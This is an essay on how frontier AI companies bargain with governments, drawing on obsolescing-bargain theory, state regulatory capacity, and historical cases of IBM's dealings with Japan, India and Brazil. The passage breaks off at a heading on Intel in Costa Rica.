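# Frontier AI companies as diplomatic actors in national policy formation

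## How companies bargain with states, and what state capacity means

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like other large businesses, they sell to governments and lobby legislators, but they also deal with governments in a way that resembles foreign relations. Their executives meet presidents and prime ministers, sign memoranda of understanding with ministries (statements of intended cooperation, usually not legally binding), offer to build data centres, and decide which government testers may examine a model before customers get it. This direct negotiation and relationship-building is called corporate diplomacy.

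Oil companies, carmakers and computer makers have bargained for decades with host countries, meaning any state outside the company's home country in which it invests, sells or seeks influence. The host usually wanted jobs, exports and know-how, and pursued them through industrial policy: subsidies, government purchasing, protection from imports, or conditions on foreign investors. Governments want the same things from AI companies, but many also want to make sure that the most capable models are safe, which means regulating the companies whose money and cooperation they are seeking. The main question about this kind of diplomacy is whether it leaves a state better or worse able to regulate, and the older theory of bargaining between companies and states is a good place to start.

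### In what sense a company can be a diplomatic actor

Denmark was the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry. Its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced the post in January 2017, saying that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*. Casper Klynge, until then ambassador to Indonesia, started that September, with an office in Silicon Valley and teams in Denmark and Asia. In GovInsider's *Meet the world’s first Tech Ambassador*, Klynge called the companies "foreign policy actors in their own right". His job was to build partnerships with them, spot trends early for Danish policymakers and help modernise the foreign ministry. He also had a mandate "to disagree, to convince, and to express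 concern".

The Danish Tech Ambassador's daily work was fairly ordinary embassy work. In *The TechPlomacy Approach*, the Office of the Danish Tech Ambassador describes taking Danish authorities' questions and worries to the companies and sending diplomatic cables home. It gives the companies' power as one reason for the initiative and policymakers' growing difficulty in keeping up with new technology as another. The second reason bears more directly on regulation, because a government that struggles to keep up has to ask the companies for information. The ambassador later moved from California to Copenhagen. The office explained in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that the issues had spread far beyond the American West Coast.

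Claims that companies are more powerful than countries need some care. Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), a Reuters report on Klynge's appointment, compared Denmark's gross domestic product of $310 billion with Facebook's market value of $437 billion. GDP is what a country produces in a year and market value is the price of an entire company, so the comparison tells us little about whether Denmark or Facebook could force the other to do anything. Denmark can tax Facebook's Danish business, fine it or shut it out, while Facebook can refuse to invest, withdraw a service or complain.

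Companies lack the territory, legal sovereignty and public mandate that states have. Raymond Vernon, the Harvard scholar who founded the study of relations between multinationals and states, built his work on this contrast. As Eden (2000) summarises it in *The realist adjusts the sails*, a company pursues profit across the world and answers to its shareholders, while a state has economic, social and political aims, acts within its borders and answers to its citizens. Vernon thought both were legitimate in their own spheres, but that a state grants legal standing to the companies inside its borders, which no company can do for a state. Some companies once held state-like powers. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that the British East India Company had a private army and collected taxes, neither of which any AI company does today.

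Under international law, a contract between a state and a foreign company does not bind the company's home state. In 1933 Iran signed a concession, a contract to extract oil, with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, the British government took up the company's cause before the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two countries because the League of Nations had helped to broker it. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)* (1952), the court rejected this argument and found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction. Britain was not a party to the contract, so neither government owed the other anything under it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's memorandum with a foreign ministry does not commit the company's home government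 to anything.

### The obsolescing bargain

Vernon's best-known idea, the obsolescing bargain from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), is that a deal between a company and a host country shifts in the host's favor after it is signed. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the sequence. The company starts with more bargaining power because it can invest in several countries or has skills the host lacks, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has built a mine or a refinery, it cannot move it. Over the years, the host's officials start to think they are getting too little, especially if the project is more profitable than expected and the profits flow abroad. Vernon's phrase for this attitude, as Eden quotes it, was "What have you done for me lately?" Local firms meanwhile learn the business, so the host needs the company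 less. Eventually the government reopens the terms, with demands that range from higher taxes to seizure.

Suppose a company is considering a plant that would cost 500 to build and earn 1,200 over its life, after running costs. Another country has offered a site that would net the company 400. Ignore interest, and let T be the host country's total tax and other charges.

| | Before construction | After construction |
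|---|---|---|
| Company's return if it goes ahead or stays | 1,200 − 500 − T | 1,200 − T |
| Company's return if it goes elsewhere or leaves | 400 | 100 |
| Most the host can take | 300 | 1,100 |

Before construction, the project is worth 700 to the company, after subtracting the 500 cost of building the plant but before tax. The company could make 400 elsewhere, so the host can tax it up to 300. Once the plant is built, the 500 has been spent, the rival offer has lapsed, and selling the plant would bring only 100. The company now does better to stay at any tax up to 1,100, even though at that level it loses 400 on the whole venture.

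The host's ceiling has risen by 800, which is the 500 sunk in construction plus the 400 from the lapsed rival offer, less the 100 that the company can still recover by selling. A company that can prevent these changes keeps its bargaining power. Suppose it spends the 500 in five instalments of 100, the other country's offer stays open, and a part-built plant has no resale value. After the first instalment, staying is worth 1,200 − 400 − T and leaving is worth 400, so the host can take at most 400. Its ceiling has risen by the 100 that the company has sunk.

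The host can lose too, because a company that expects to pay 1,100 will not build, and the host then does not get even the 300. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, treat this as a hold-up problem, in which one side can rewrite a deal after the other has committed its money. An investment treaty that limits the host's freedom to change the terms can solve it. But they also find that if a few poor countries sign such treaties, this may lead all the others to sign, which can leave all of them worse off.

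Vernon's theory fits the history of mines and oil wells fairly well. A wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s was largely consistent with it, though companies still had some influence over the outcome. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no such allies in Chile and got nothing.

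The theory fits manufacturing much less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that power did not generally shift towards the host country. It could shift where the technology was mature and the plant was largely separate from the company's global production. Where the technology kept changing, the company lost bargaining power very slowly and could even gain it. Eden and colleagues review case studies with similar findings. Mexico's government had the most leverage over foreign carmakers before they entered. Afterwards, local suppliers and dealers supported the carmakers, and the government still hoped to get more technology from them. In India between 1973 and 1985, companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better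 able to keep their terms.

Kobrin measured success by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company owned, which is a rough guide. A 60 per cent share is a poor result for a company that wanted 100 per cent when the host wanted it to have 50, but a rather good one for a company that wanted 66 per cent when the host wanted it to have 40. The study also covers only American companies in developing countries, whereas AI companies bargain with rich states as well. Still, the main finding fits the argument about instalments, that a host that needs the next version of a technology has reason to go easy on the company that will supply it. Kobrin notes that in Vernon's account, too, companies recovered their early advantage when an industry's technology grew more demanding, and that something similar happened in oil once drilling moved into deep water.

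An AI company can be vulnerable to a government and also able to put pressure on the same government, because its data centre stays in the country but it can withdraw access to the model running there. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI in developing countries, applies the obsolescing bargain to data centres in its chapter *AI’s Political Impact*. Once a data centre is built, the government can raise the tax rate, reopen the terms for land or electricity, or require companies to keep data in the country. Companies know this, and may respond by making shorter commitments and transferring fewer skills. The chapter also describes the pressure companies can put on governments. Changing supplier is costly throughout the AI industry, so the possibility that a company will scale back or leave is credible even if nobody at the company mentions it.

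By the 2000s many business scholars thought Vernon's theory was outdated, since governments had gone from restricting foreign investors to courting them. Eden and colleagues proposed keeping its core idea, that goals, resources and constraints decide the outcome, but dropping the assumption that power always moves towards the host. In their "political bargaining model", companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, and consumers, unions and treaty commitments also influence the bargaining. This flexibility makes the model less predictive, but it fits AI regulation better than a model of a single entry deal, since a government may be discussing a safety law, a data centre and a public-sector contract with the same company at the same time.

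### Triangular diplomacy

Vernon's bargain has two parties, but Kennecott's escape in Chile depended on others. So did the defeat of Canada's National Energy Program. Foreign oil companies that opposed the program moved rigs out of the country, cancelled investments and got the United States government to intervene on their behalf. Strange, Stopford and Henley (1991) described this wider bargaining in *Rival States, Rival Firms*. They used studies of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya to argue that diplomacy had become triangular, with states negotiating with other states and with companies, and companies negotiating with one another. A move in any one of these negotiations changes what is possible in the other two.

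Stopford and Strange's explanation, in the book's opening chapter, *The New Diplomacy*, was that governments now competed less for territory than for the means to create wealth within it. Since companies control many of those means, industrial policy was starting to outrank foreign and defence policy in deciding where resources went. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy*, Strange (1992) urged scholars of international relations to study companies as actors in world politics. Stopford (2005) recalled in *Revisiting Rival States* that by the late 1980s governments had dropped their suspicion of multinationals and were offering them generous incentives.

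The claim that economics was overtaking security has held up less well than the triangle itself. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all non-Americans from using its model Fable 5, as the Danish trade publication Computerworld reported in *Det betyder USA's forbud mod vigtig AI-model* (2026). Two days later Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026) described talks between the European Union and the United States on a special arrangement to restore access to Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. European customers had contracts with a company, but governments had to negotiate to try to restore their service. In a 1981 article that Eden quotes, Vernon had already asked how states would deal with so many of their companies serving as channels for the influence of other states.

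### What a state needs in order to regulate

Bargaining theory is mostly about who gets the larger share of the money. Safety regulation raises the separate question of whether the state can find out what a company is doing and make it stop. Independent state capacity is the state's ability to obtain and judge information about AI systems, make decisions and enforce them without the consent of the company concerned. Its four parts are access to systems, expertise, money and legal authority.

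Outsiders can try any AI product that is on sale, but access for pre-release testing is harder to get, and access to a company's internal records is harder still. Singh and Reuel point out that when OpenAI launched GPT-4, it declined to disclose the model's size, its training method or how it had assembled the data, all of which an oversight body might want to know.

Expertise means having people who can design a test and tell a worrying result from a harmless one. The *AI's Political Impact* chapter warns that officials who lack it may end up relying on the companies they regulate to explain the technology's capabilities and risks. Denmark created its tech ambassador partly to address this problem, though an ambassador still learns a good deal from what the companies choose to say.

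A government needs money to pay those people and to buy the computing power their tests use, and it can lose some of that money in bargaining with companies. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data-centre companies, and Uzbekistan offers AI investors tax exemptions and cheap electricity. The lost revenue might never have reached a safety regulator, but a government that has given away a great deal to attract an industry may be unwilling to pay for policing it.

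States have more legal authority than any other form of capacity. They can close their markets, set the terms of public contracts, restrict exports and fine companies that break the law. But they may lack a specific power to demand a model for testing or delay its release, and general powers are a clumsy substitute. An agency that can ban a product but can't examine it must either act without knowing enough about it or do nothing.

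The word "independent" applies to each part separately. Testers with a statutory right to examine a model usually look much the same as testers who have access because the company agreed to it, but only those with the statutory right are still entitled to examine the model if the company objects.

### Crowding out, crowding in and dependence

Engagement with companies crowds out state capacity if it leaves the state with less capacity than it would otherwise have built. For example, a ministry might shelve plans for its own testing laboratory because a company has offered free briefings. Engagement crowds in capacity if it leaves the state with more, for instance because civil servants learn to test models through a voluntary arrangement and parliament then gives them a legal right to do so.

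A dependent state has capacity, and may use it well, but a company or a foreign government can take it away. A laboratory with a hundred excellent scientists is dependent if they can test only the models that companies agree to send. In June 2026, users of Fable 5 outside the United States depended on a foreign government as much as on Anthropic. Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, concluded in Computerworld that AI is less a product that Danes buy than a geopolitical piece they do not own. The obvious remedy is sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure or models over which a state claims control, but *AI's Political Impact* notes that a country with its own data centre may still need foreign chips and software to run it.

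Dependence and crowding in can occur together. A voluntary agreement may give a state far more testing capacity than it would otherwise have, but all of that capacity may be revocable. Regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry, is a separate problem because it can happen even when a state has ample capacity.

Telling these apart requires evidence of what the state would have done without the company. Suppose a country employs 10 AI testers when it signs an agreement with a company and 30 three years later, while a similar country with no agreement goes from 10 to 50. The agreement probably left the first country with 20 fewer testers than it would otherwise have had, even though the growth in its staff looks like crowding in. Finding a country that is similar enough to compare is hard. Governments short of expertise may be the keenest to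 sign, in which case weak capacity would lead to agreements but appear to result from them. Ministers who are excited about AI may also sign agreements and hire testers, with neither causing the other.

Good comparisons are scarce, so documentary evidence matters. If a bill or budget request predates talks with a company, and officials then drop it and cite the talks as their reason, that is strong evidence of crowding out. If they had already dropped it for lack of votes, the company is probably not to blame. Evidence of crowding in would be capacity that extends beyond the original partner, such as testers who trained on one company's models and can now examine a competitor's, or a law that draws on the findings of voluntary testing.

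The best evidence of a state's dependence on an AI company is what happens when access is refused. If the company withholds a model or a foreign government blocks it, the state either gets what it needs another way or the work stops. Refusals are rare, so analysts usually have to judge dependence from the terms of the arrangement: who may end it, how much notice they must give, and whether any statute would take its place.

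One agreement can also strengthen some of the four parts of capacity while weakening others. A ministry might gain a trained team of testers and, in the same year, abandon the bill that would have given them a right of entry. A single combined score would hide that trade-off. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on how long the company keeps letting the testers in.

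## IBM and the computer policies of Japan, India and Brazil

In the 1960s and 1970s, IBM was by far the largest computer company in the world. It often leased its machines instead of selling them, and it insisted on owning its foreign subsidiaries outright. Japan, India and Brazil all wanted computer industries of their own, and each government controlled something IBM needed, such as permission to send money abroad or import parts. Under the obsolescing bargain, their bargaining power should have grown over time. The three governments got very different results, partly because they asked for different things and partly because their officials differed in their ability to check what IBM told them.

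### Japan trades royalties for patents

The Japanese government had leverage over IBM through its control of foreign exchange. A 1949 law meant to protect the balance of payments barred IBM Japan from sending its American parent the patent and technical fees due on machines it sold in Japan. In 1956 the subsidiary proposed a technical cooperation agreement with its parent that would let it pay royalties under a separate law on foreign investment, but the agreement needed government approval. The following year the government passed a law to promote the electronics industry, and Japanese manufacturers wanted licences for IBM's basic computer patents. IBM refused to grant them, so the government withheld unconditional approval of the agreement.

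The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which supervised the computer makers, negotiated between the two sides. They settled at the end of October 1960, according to *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020), from the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. IBM agreed to license its current and future patents for five years, for royalties of 5 per cent on sales of systems and machines and 1 per cent on components. Eight companies, including NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, had initialled agreements by November, and in December the Foreign Investment Council approved IBM Japan's arrangement with its parent.

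MITI negotiated these terms with IBM. Once IBM had conceded the patents, the ministry accepted everything else in IBM's counterproposal. IBM's main threat was to keep withholding the patents, which would have left Japanese companies to build computers without the right to use basic inventions. MITI was well placed to judge the patents' value because it could ask companies that were trying to build the same kind of machine.

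The manufacturers also had a cash problem that patents did not solve. IBM rented out its computers in Japan, and a company that rents has to pay for a machine long before the rent covers the cost. If a computer costs 100 to build and brings in 30 a year, a manufacturer that places ten in its first year spends 1,000 and collects 300. If it places twenty more the next year, it spends 2,000 and collects 900, so it has to borrow more as its business grows.

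In August 1961, seven manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) with the government's backing. JECC bought computers from the manufacturers and rented them to customers, using loans from a state investment fund, banks and life insurers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* (2020), customers could return a machine after the first year with three months' notice, and the manufacturer then had to buy it back at its remaining book value. Manufacturers therefore received their money early but still bore the cost of machines that customers soon stopped wanting.

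Japan used protection, financial aid and joint research to help its computer companies. Such support often makes companies sluggish, but Anchordoguy argues in *Computers Inc.* (1990), the standard history in English, that Japan avoided this by keeping the companies in keen competition with one another. Anchordoguy also credits JECC with a key part in helping them compete with IBM.

IBM's share of the Japanese market for large business computers stayed near 75 per cent for most of the 1960s and into the early 1970s, according to *The Japanese Conspiracy*, a polemical book by Marvin Wolf that a member of the US House of Representatives read into the record in 1989. The figure leaves out smaller machines, which are usually easier for newcomers to build. If it is roughly right, Japanese manufacturers had still not displaced IBM in large computers after a decade of licences and subsidised rentals.

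Later in the 1970s Fujitsu, one of the original licensees, was making large computers good enough to sell in IBM's home market. TIME's *COMPUTERS* reported that the Massachusetts Mutual Life Insurance Company, a longtime IBM customer, paid $5.5 million for a machine designed by the American engineer Gene Amdahl and built by Fujitsu, $1.3 million less than the price of the IBM equivalent. Fujitsu by then owned about 30 per cent of Amdahl's company. It is hard to say how much of this Japan owed to the 1960 bargain, because the licences came with import controls, cheap finance and research subsidies.

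### India and the second-hand computers

IBM came to India in the early 1950s at the invitation of Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru and dominated the market by 1970. Its most popular model there in the 1970s was the 1401. IBM usually bought back 1401s that were obsolete elsewhere, refurbished them and leased them to Indian customers for 850,000 rupees a year. According to Scroll.in, the price included maintenance and an engineer to help with programming, and the service was good enough to sharpen the skills of many Indian engineers.

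The Indian government's Electronics Committee, headed by the physicist Vikram Sarabhai, wanted IBM to stop. IBM replied that India should advance in computing step by step. Business Today sides with the committee, arguing that the leases made customers dependent on IBM and held back their own engineering and programming.

Officials also suspected that IBM was hiding profits. They alleged that it imported old 1401s at very low book values and then leased or sold them at its standard world prices. Part of the proceeds went to the parent company as a charge for headquarters costs, including research. IBM answered that every subsidiary paid this charge for the right to sell whatever the parent invented, according to *The Changing Multinational Corporation* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987), a study based on interviews with IBM executives and Indian officials. By the study's figures, IBM made only about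 $5 million in India over 25 years, on an investment of $8 million. This does not show whether IBM was hiding profits, since moving them into a headquarters charge would lower the profits it reported.

IBM made offers to the Indian government well before the law that finally drove it out. In April 1968 it applied for a licence to build 67 of its newer System/360 computers in India, and officials asked why its subsidiary had to be wholly foreign-owned. Over the next two years IBM offered to set up an advisory board, reinvest 40 per cent of profits, provide two research scholarships a year, give technical data to an Indian supplier and work with a state company on building air-defence computers. It would not offer shares, saying its worldwide operations ruled this out, and it never received the licence.

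Parliament passed the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act in September 1973, and it came into force on 1 January 1974. The act set a ceiling on foreign ownership that depended on what a company did:

| Type of business | Highest foreign share allowed |
|---|---|
| Trading, or manufacturing with unsophisticated technology | 40% |
| A mixture of sophisticated technology and trading | 51% |
| Sophisticated technology or specially designated work | 74% |
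| Exports only | 100% |

In November 1975 the Reserve Bank of India told IBM to reduce its stake in IBM India to 40 per cent within two years. A computer company might have expected to be allowed a 74 per cent stake, but 70 to 80 per cent of IBM India's revenue came from leasing, data-processing services and making punched cards, which the government classed as trading or simple technology.

In April 1976 IBM made a counter-offer that would have split its Indian business between two companies. An Indian company, 40 per cent owned by IBM, would take over its four data centres. A second company, wholly owned by IBM, would make equipment for export, develop software for customers abroad and sell imported computers to Indian users with special needs. IBM also offered to end leasing, which brought in about half its Indian revenue, to let Indian organisations use its patents, and to set up a scientific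 centre and a testing laboratory. The offer also included a $6 million research grant, according to American embassy cables quoted on the blog The Long Revolution.

The plan would have left IBM in full control of sales and maintenance. Negandhi and Palia note that maintenance was the main reason customers chose IBM, and IBM asked to keep offering it. However, the government had founded the Computer Maintenance Corporation to service imported computers. This changed how Indian law applied to IBM, because once an Indian company could do the work, officials no longer had to treat it as sophisticated technology, and a wholly foreign-owned company could not get permission to do it.

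By then, several Indian bodies could judge IBM's claims. Dinesh Sharma, a historian of Indian computing, wrote in The Wire that the Department of Electronics, founded in 1971, had made ending IBM's monopoly one of its goals. The auditor general had questioned IBM's dealings with the railways, and parliament's Public Accounts Committee followed up with an inquiry and accused the company of defrauding the country through its internal pricing. According to Sharma, the department still hoped for a settlement when the government changed in March 1977.

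The new prime minister, Morarji Desai, told IBM that July that he could make no exception. The industry minister, George Fernandes, told Sharma many years later that IBM's representatives had boasted of refusing the same demand from Charles de Gaulle, and that he had replied "You get out". According to the files, however, Fernandes was acting on the recommendation of the committee that administered the act. Desai denied in the Parliament of India (1977) that any compromise had been under negotiation. He said the only proposals discussed would have brought IBM into line with the law.

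Almost the only threat IBM had made was to leave India, and on 7 November 1977 it told the government that it would. It then had about 800 employees there. About 750 customers rented its equipment, 168 had bought theirs and some 350 used its data centres. Desai also told the Parliament of India that IBM had offered to sell the rented machines for three months' rent, which would be roughly 212,500 rupees for a 1401 rented at the usual price. According to records of the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 1977), IBM also agreed to transfer its spare parts, tools and test equipment to the Computer Maintenance Corporation. A group of 200 employees formed a company that bought the data centres and the punched-card business. IBM ceased operations in India on 21 May 1978.

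India was able to let IBM leave and still keep its computers running, which it probably could not have done ten years earlier. Grieco's *Between dependency and autonomy* (1982) examines this growth in capacity. Many development scholars then accepted dependency theory, which predicts that a poor country will fail to build an industry whose technology belongs to multinationals. Grieco argued that a bargaining theory fitted India's record better. The country's institutions for dealing with computer companies improved over time, while changes in technology and industry structure gave it more suppliers to choose from. Negandhi and Palia similarly argue that the arrival of European and Japanese companies in world markets in the 1970s made host governments less dependent on American ones.

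Grieco's argument better explains why India could refuse IBM than what it gained by refusing. IBM had little at stake in India, which supplied about 0.1 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and conceding on ownership there might have encouraged larger countries to ask for the same. Dedrick and Kraemer later found that India's own computer industry mainly assembled imported components and added little or no value.

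In November 1984 the Indian government relaxed its controls, cutting the duty on computers not available in India from 135 to 60 per cent. IBM was soon selling from Australia to Indian customers. Its first contracts included supplying machines for a railway reservation system that the Computer Maintenance Corporation was developing.

### Brazil reserves the market for small computers

IBM had operated in Brazil since 1924, and in 1970 no Brazilian company made computers, though some Brazilian engineers wanted to. Several universities taught electronics, and students at one had built a working computer in 1961, but the obvious career for a graduate was selling for IBM. Evans (1986), in *Informática, a metamorfose da dependência*, calls these engineers frustrated nationalist technicians. They found allies at the national development bank, which wanted a broader industrial base, and in the navy,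 which had ordered six British frigates full of electronics and did not want to depend on foreigners to maintain them.

In 1972 Brazil's planning ministry created a small commission, CAPRE, to coordinate the government's purchases of data-processing equipment. Its work was routine until the oil crisis, when the country was short of foreign currency and its computer imports had risen from $13.3 million in 1969 to $99.8 million in 1974. In December 1975 the government gave CAPRE the power to approve or refuse computer imports. CAPRE's staff saw that this also gave them power over manufacturing, because nobody could build a computer in Brazil without imported parts. In 1976 they examined about 2,000 requests worth $250 million and approved $115 million worth.

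IBM challenged them that year by announcing that it would build a minicomputer, the System/32, at its Brazilian plant. It advertised heavily, collected about 400 expressions of interest from customers, and took its case to the planning minister, João Paulo dos Reis Velloso, and to President Ernesto Geisel. IBM's offer was reasonable. It would make a proven machine in Brazil at low cost, and exports would help the balance of payments. Evans thinks a moderate nationalist could easily have called it a victory.

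CAPRE responded in July 1976 by recommending that the market be divided. Foreign companies could continue to supply medium and large computers, but policy for small ones should aim for Brazilian control of both the technology and the decisions. In June 1977 it invited bids to make minicomputers, with local ownership, technology transfer and export potential among the criteria. IBM and the other large multinationals proposed wholly owned operations and lost. CAPRE chose the state-backed company Cobra and three Brazilian consortia, and later added a fifth company. The consortia could license a foreign design once but had to develop the next model themselves. Their payments for the technology could not exceed 3 per cent of net sales, below the 5 per cent that IBM had charged in Japan.

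Adler (1987), whose account in *The Power of Ideology* is based on interviews, believes that IBM might have kept a place in the Brazilian market if it had accepted a few of the conditions. He describes CAPRE's staff as "guerrillas" who ran a policy their own ministers did not fully know about. They wanted wholly Brazilian companies but would accept joint ventures if necessary, and Velloso was undecided. IBM's management refused to consider joint ventures. José Bonifácio de Abreu Amorim, the president of IBM's Brazilian subsidiary, asked whether Ford needed permission every time it introduced a new car, and the company's lobbying offended nationalists once the newspapers took up the story.

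IBM was flexible about almost everything except ownership. In January 1985 Mexico rejected its plan for a wholly owned microcomputer factory, but approved it some months later after IBM promised a semiconductor development centre for local industry, purchases from Mexican suppliers and software production for Latin America. The Japanese government had also got what it wanted by asking for patents. India and Brazil asked for shares or control, and in the end had to do without IBM in the parts of the market they cared about.

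Other American companies threatened Brazil more openly. A Burroughs manager said multinationals would put their factories in neighbouring countries if Brazil protected its market. Data General, a minicomputer maker, had refused to transfer its technology to Cobra. In 1977 it asked the US government to press Brazil to open its market, and to offer in return to ease American measures against Brazilian exports. It warned that other countries would copy Brazil's policy if it worked. This was the kind of triangular diplomacy Strange later described, but the US government did not intervene directly, and Data General stayed out of the Brazilian market.

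CAPRE's expertise made the policy possible. Until 1972 Brazil's computer professionals had relied heavily on free training courses run by the multinationals. The development bank and other agencies then paid for university research and graduate courses, and by the time IBM made its proposal CAPRE had staff who could argue with the company about technology and persuade their ministers. But the intelligence service distrusted them as left-wingers. In 1979 a new government replaced CAPRE with a Special Secretariat of Informatics (SEI) under the National Security Council, and the SEI kept only about seven of CAPRE's 40 or so staff.

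SEI turned out to be tougher than its critics expected. In August 1980 it let IBM build a medium-sized computer, the 4331, on condition that 85 per cent of it was Brazilian by the government's index. The computer also had to have at least two megabytes of memory, to stop IBM from selling cut-down versions that would compete with Brazilian minicomputers. IBM could sell two machines in Brazil for every three it exported, up to 242 over four years. It also agreed to make magnetic disks in Brazil for export. Brazilian manufacturers protested that the deal would suffocate them. By Evans's count, only 21 of the machines had been installed in Brazil by 1982.

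In October 1984 Brazil's Congress wrote the policy into the National Informatics Law, which gave Brazilian companies eight more years of protection from foreign competition. By then the companies had their own trade association, which barred foreign members and lobbied hard for the bill.

### What the reserve cost and what it built

The protected companies' sales rose from $190 million in 1979 to $687 million in 1983, during a severe recession, and their market share rose from 23 to 46 per cent. In 1983 they employed 1,353 graduates in research and development, about a third of their graduate staff, while the multinationals' subsidiaries employed 121. Evans estimated that the policy had added about 1,200 research jobs. He assumed that if the multinationals had held the entire market, their research staff would have grown in line with sales, to 224.

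Customers paid for this policy through higher prices. According to Adler, the average computer in Brazil cost about two and a half times the world price. He argues that the government's willingness to pay so much sustained the policy for almost a decade, and notes that the share of Brazilian companies' sales based on local technology rose from 31 to 53 per cent between 1979 and 1981. Evans reports that by mid-1984 some Brazilian copies of older American microcomputers sold for less than the originals, though these were the best cases and prices were high overall.

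Evans and Adler agree that the state, and a few determined officials within it, started Brazil's computer industry. They disagree about how much the country's dependence had shrunk. Adler acknowledges that Brazil still relied on foreign chips, but he gives most of the credit for its progress to ideology and political will. Evans thinks optimists like Adler overstate the progress and leave out the role of luck.

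Brazil was lucky to move into small computers when it did, because the established multinationals were still concentrating on large ones and the new American minicomputer companies were too busy at home to build factories abroad. Evans believes that if IBM or its rival DEC had offered in 1970 to make small machines in Brazil, the government would almost certainly have agreed. The microprocessor then put a computer's central circuits on a single chip. American chipmakers sold it to anyone, so Brazilian engineers could build microcomputers around it without a licence from IBM. The minicomputers that CAPRE had set out to protect did badly by comparison, and their makers never caught up with foreign designs. One of the officials told Evans that what they had ended up protecting was far more valuable than what they had set out to protect.

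IBM hardly suffered from the restrictions, which hurt its main rival, Burroughs, more. Its sales were more than six times Cobra's in 1983, up from four times in 1980. But foreign companies became more willing to share technology. In 1984 DEC licensed its VAX 11/750 computer for the first time to a company in which it owned no shares, and Data General licensed two of its own designs to Cobra after refusing in 1977. This is perhaps the best evidence that the reserve improved Brazil's bargaining position, although American manufacturers had already moved on to better machines.

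In 1979 Evans argued that multinationals would dominate industries like computing. He later conceded that Grieco's work on India and Adler's on Brazil had shown the need to revise this view. He wrote that companies with fast-changing technology still usually have the upper hand, but that a change in the technology can weaken their control for a while, and a state that already has trained people and capable agencies can take advantage of this.

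### The American trade action and the end of the reserve

The US government, which had stayed out of the dispute in 1977, took it up after the informatics law passed. In September 1985 it began an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets a president retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. GATT's *United States Investigation of Brazilian Informatics Law and Practices* (1985) records a note in which Brazil's foreign ministry told other trading nations that it regretted the decision. SUNS (1986), a trade news bulletin, reported that Washington was threatening Brazil's exports of shoes and clothing, which had nothing to do with computers.

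At talks in Paris in July 1986, Brazil's delegation was cordial but made no concessions, according to an American government account in the CIA's archives. The delegation did say that Brazil had no present intention of extending the trade restrictions beyond 1992. On 6 October, President Reagan found that Brazil's policies were unreasonable and restricted American commerce. Brazil then set up a group to hear companies' complaints, promised faster licensing and a right of appeal, and narrowed its list of restricted imports. Reagan suspended part of the case in December, as he explained in the *Memorandum on Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1986), but continued to press Brazil on software copyright and foreign investment.

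Brazil's lower house then passed a bill to protect software copyright, and in June 1987 Reagan suspended that part of the case too, in his *Memorandum on Brazil-United States Computer-Related Trade* (1987). He got much less on investment and told his trade representative to keep pursuing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits* reported that Washington's complaints included barriers to joint ventures and arbitrary decisions by SEI, and that influential Brazilian protectionists wanted the country to stand firm. Evans later called the conflict "acrimonious but inconclusive" in *Declínio e Hegemonia da Industrialização*. American pressure changed how Brazil ran the reserve and gave software companies legal protection, but did not end the reserve.

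Brazil's market reserve was losing support at home. By the late 1980s the microcomputer industry consisted almost entirely of copies of IBM's personal computer, which took little research to produce and often ran on smuggled or pirated software. Seward's history of the policy's last years describes how companies that did serious research were at a disadvantage against competitors that smuggled in components. Critics also complained that the government was slow to deliver the research money it had promised. One of them was Colonel Edison Dytz, who had helped design the 1984 law and fiercely defended the reserve as head of SEI.

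The state had fewer of its original experts to deal with these problems. By 1984, only one of the five people Adler had identified as the leading "guerrillas" still worked for the government. Ricardo Saur, who had run CAPRE, had become executive secretary of the manufacturers' association. Another headed a computer company that banks had helped to finance, and a third ran his own small computer company. Evans does not accuse them of selling out, and they went on arguing for a national industry. But the government now had to judge the claims of former officials who had once known enough to question IBM's.

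The reserve ended in 1992, when the law's eight years ran out. In a thesis comparing Brazil with Mexico, Beck concludes that Brazil had limited the multinationals' influence over its computer market for more than a decade. Adler and Evans had both warned that the country might become more dependent again, Adler because the technological gap could widen and Evans because of software and custom-made chips. Both also thought the policy had taught people to design computers and to negotiate with the companies that made them. Evans thought it perhaps even more important that a large part of Brazilian business now had a permanent stake in a national hardware industry, though that stake was not enough to extend the reserve.

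## Intel in Costa Rica and Apple in China

IBM gave up its business in India because it would not share ownership. Intel and Apple later reached agreements with host countries that did not require them to share ownership. Costa Rica wanted skilled jobs and a reputation that would attract more companies, while China wanted its own manufacturers to learn how to make advanced electronics. Both countries largely got what they wanted. But Intel has since decided twice to move its assembly work out of Costa Rica, and Apple has struggled to move out of China.

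### How Costa Rica won the Intel plant

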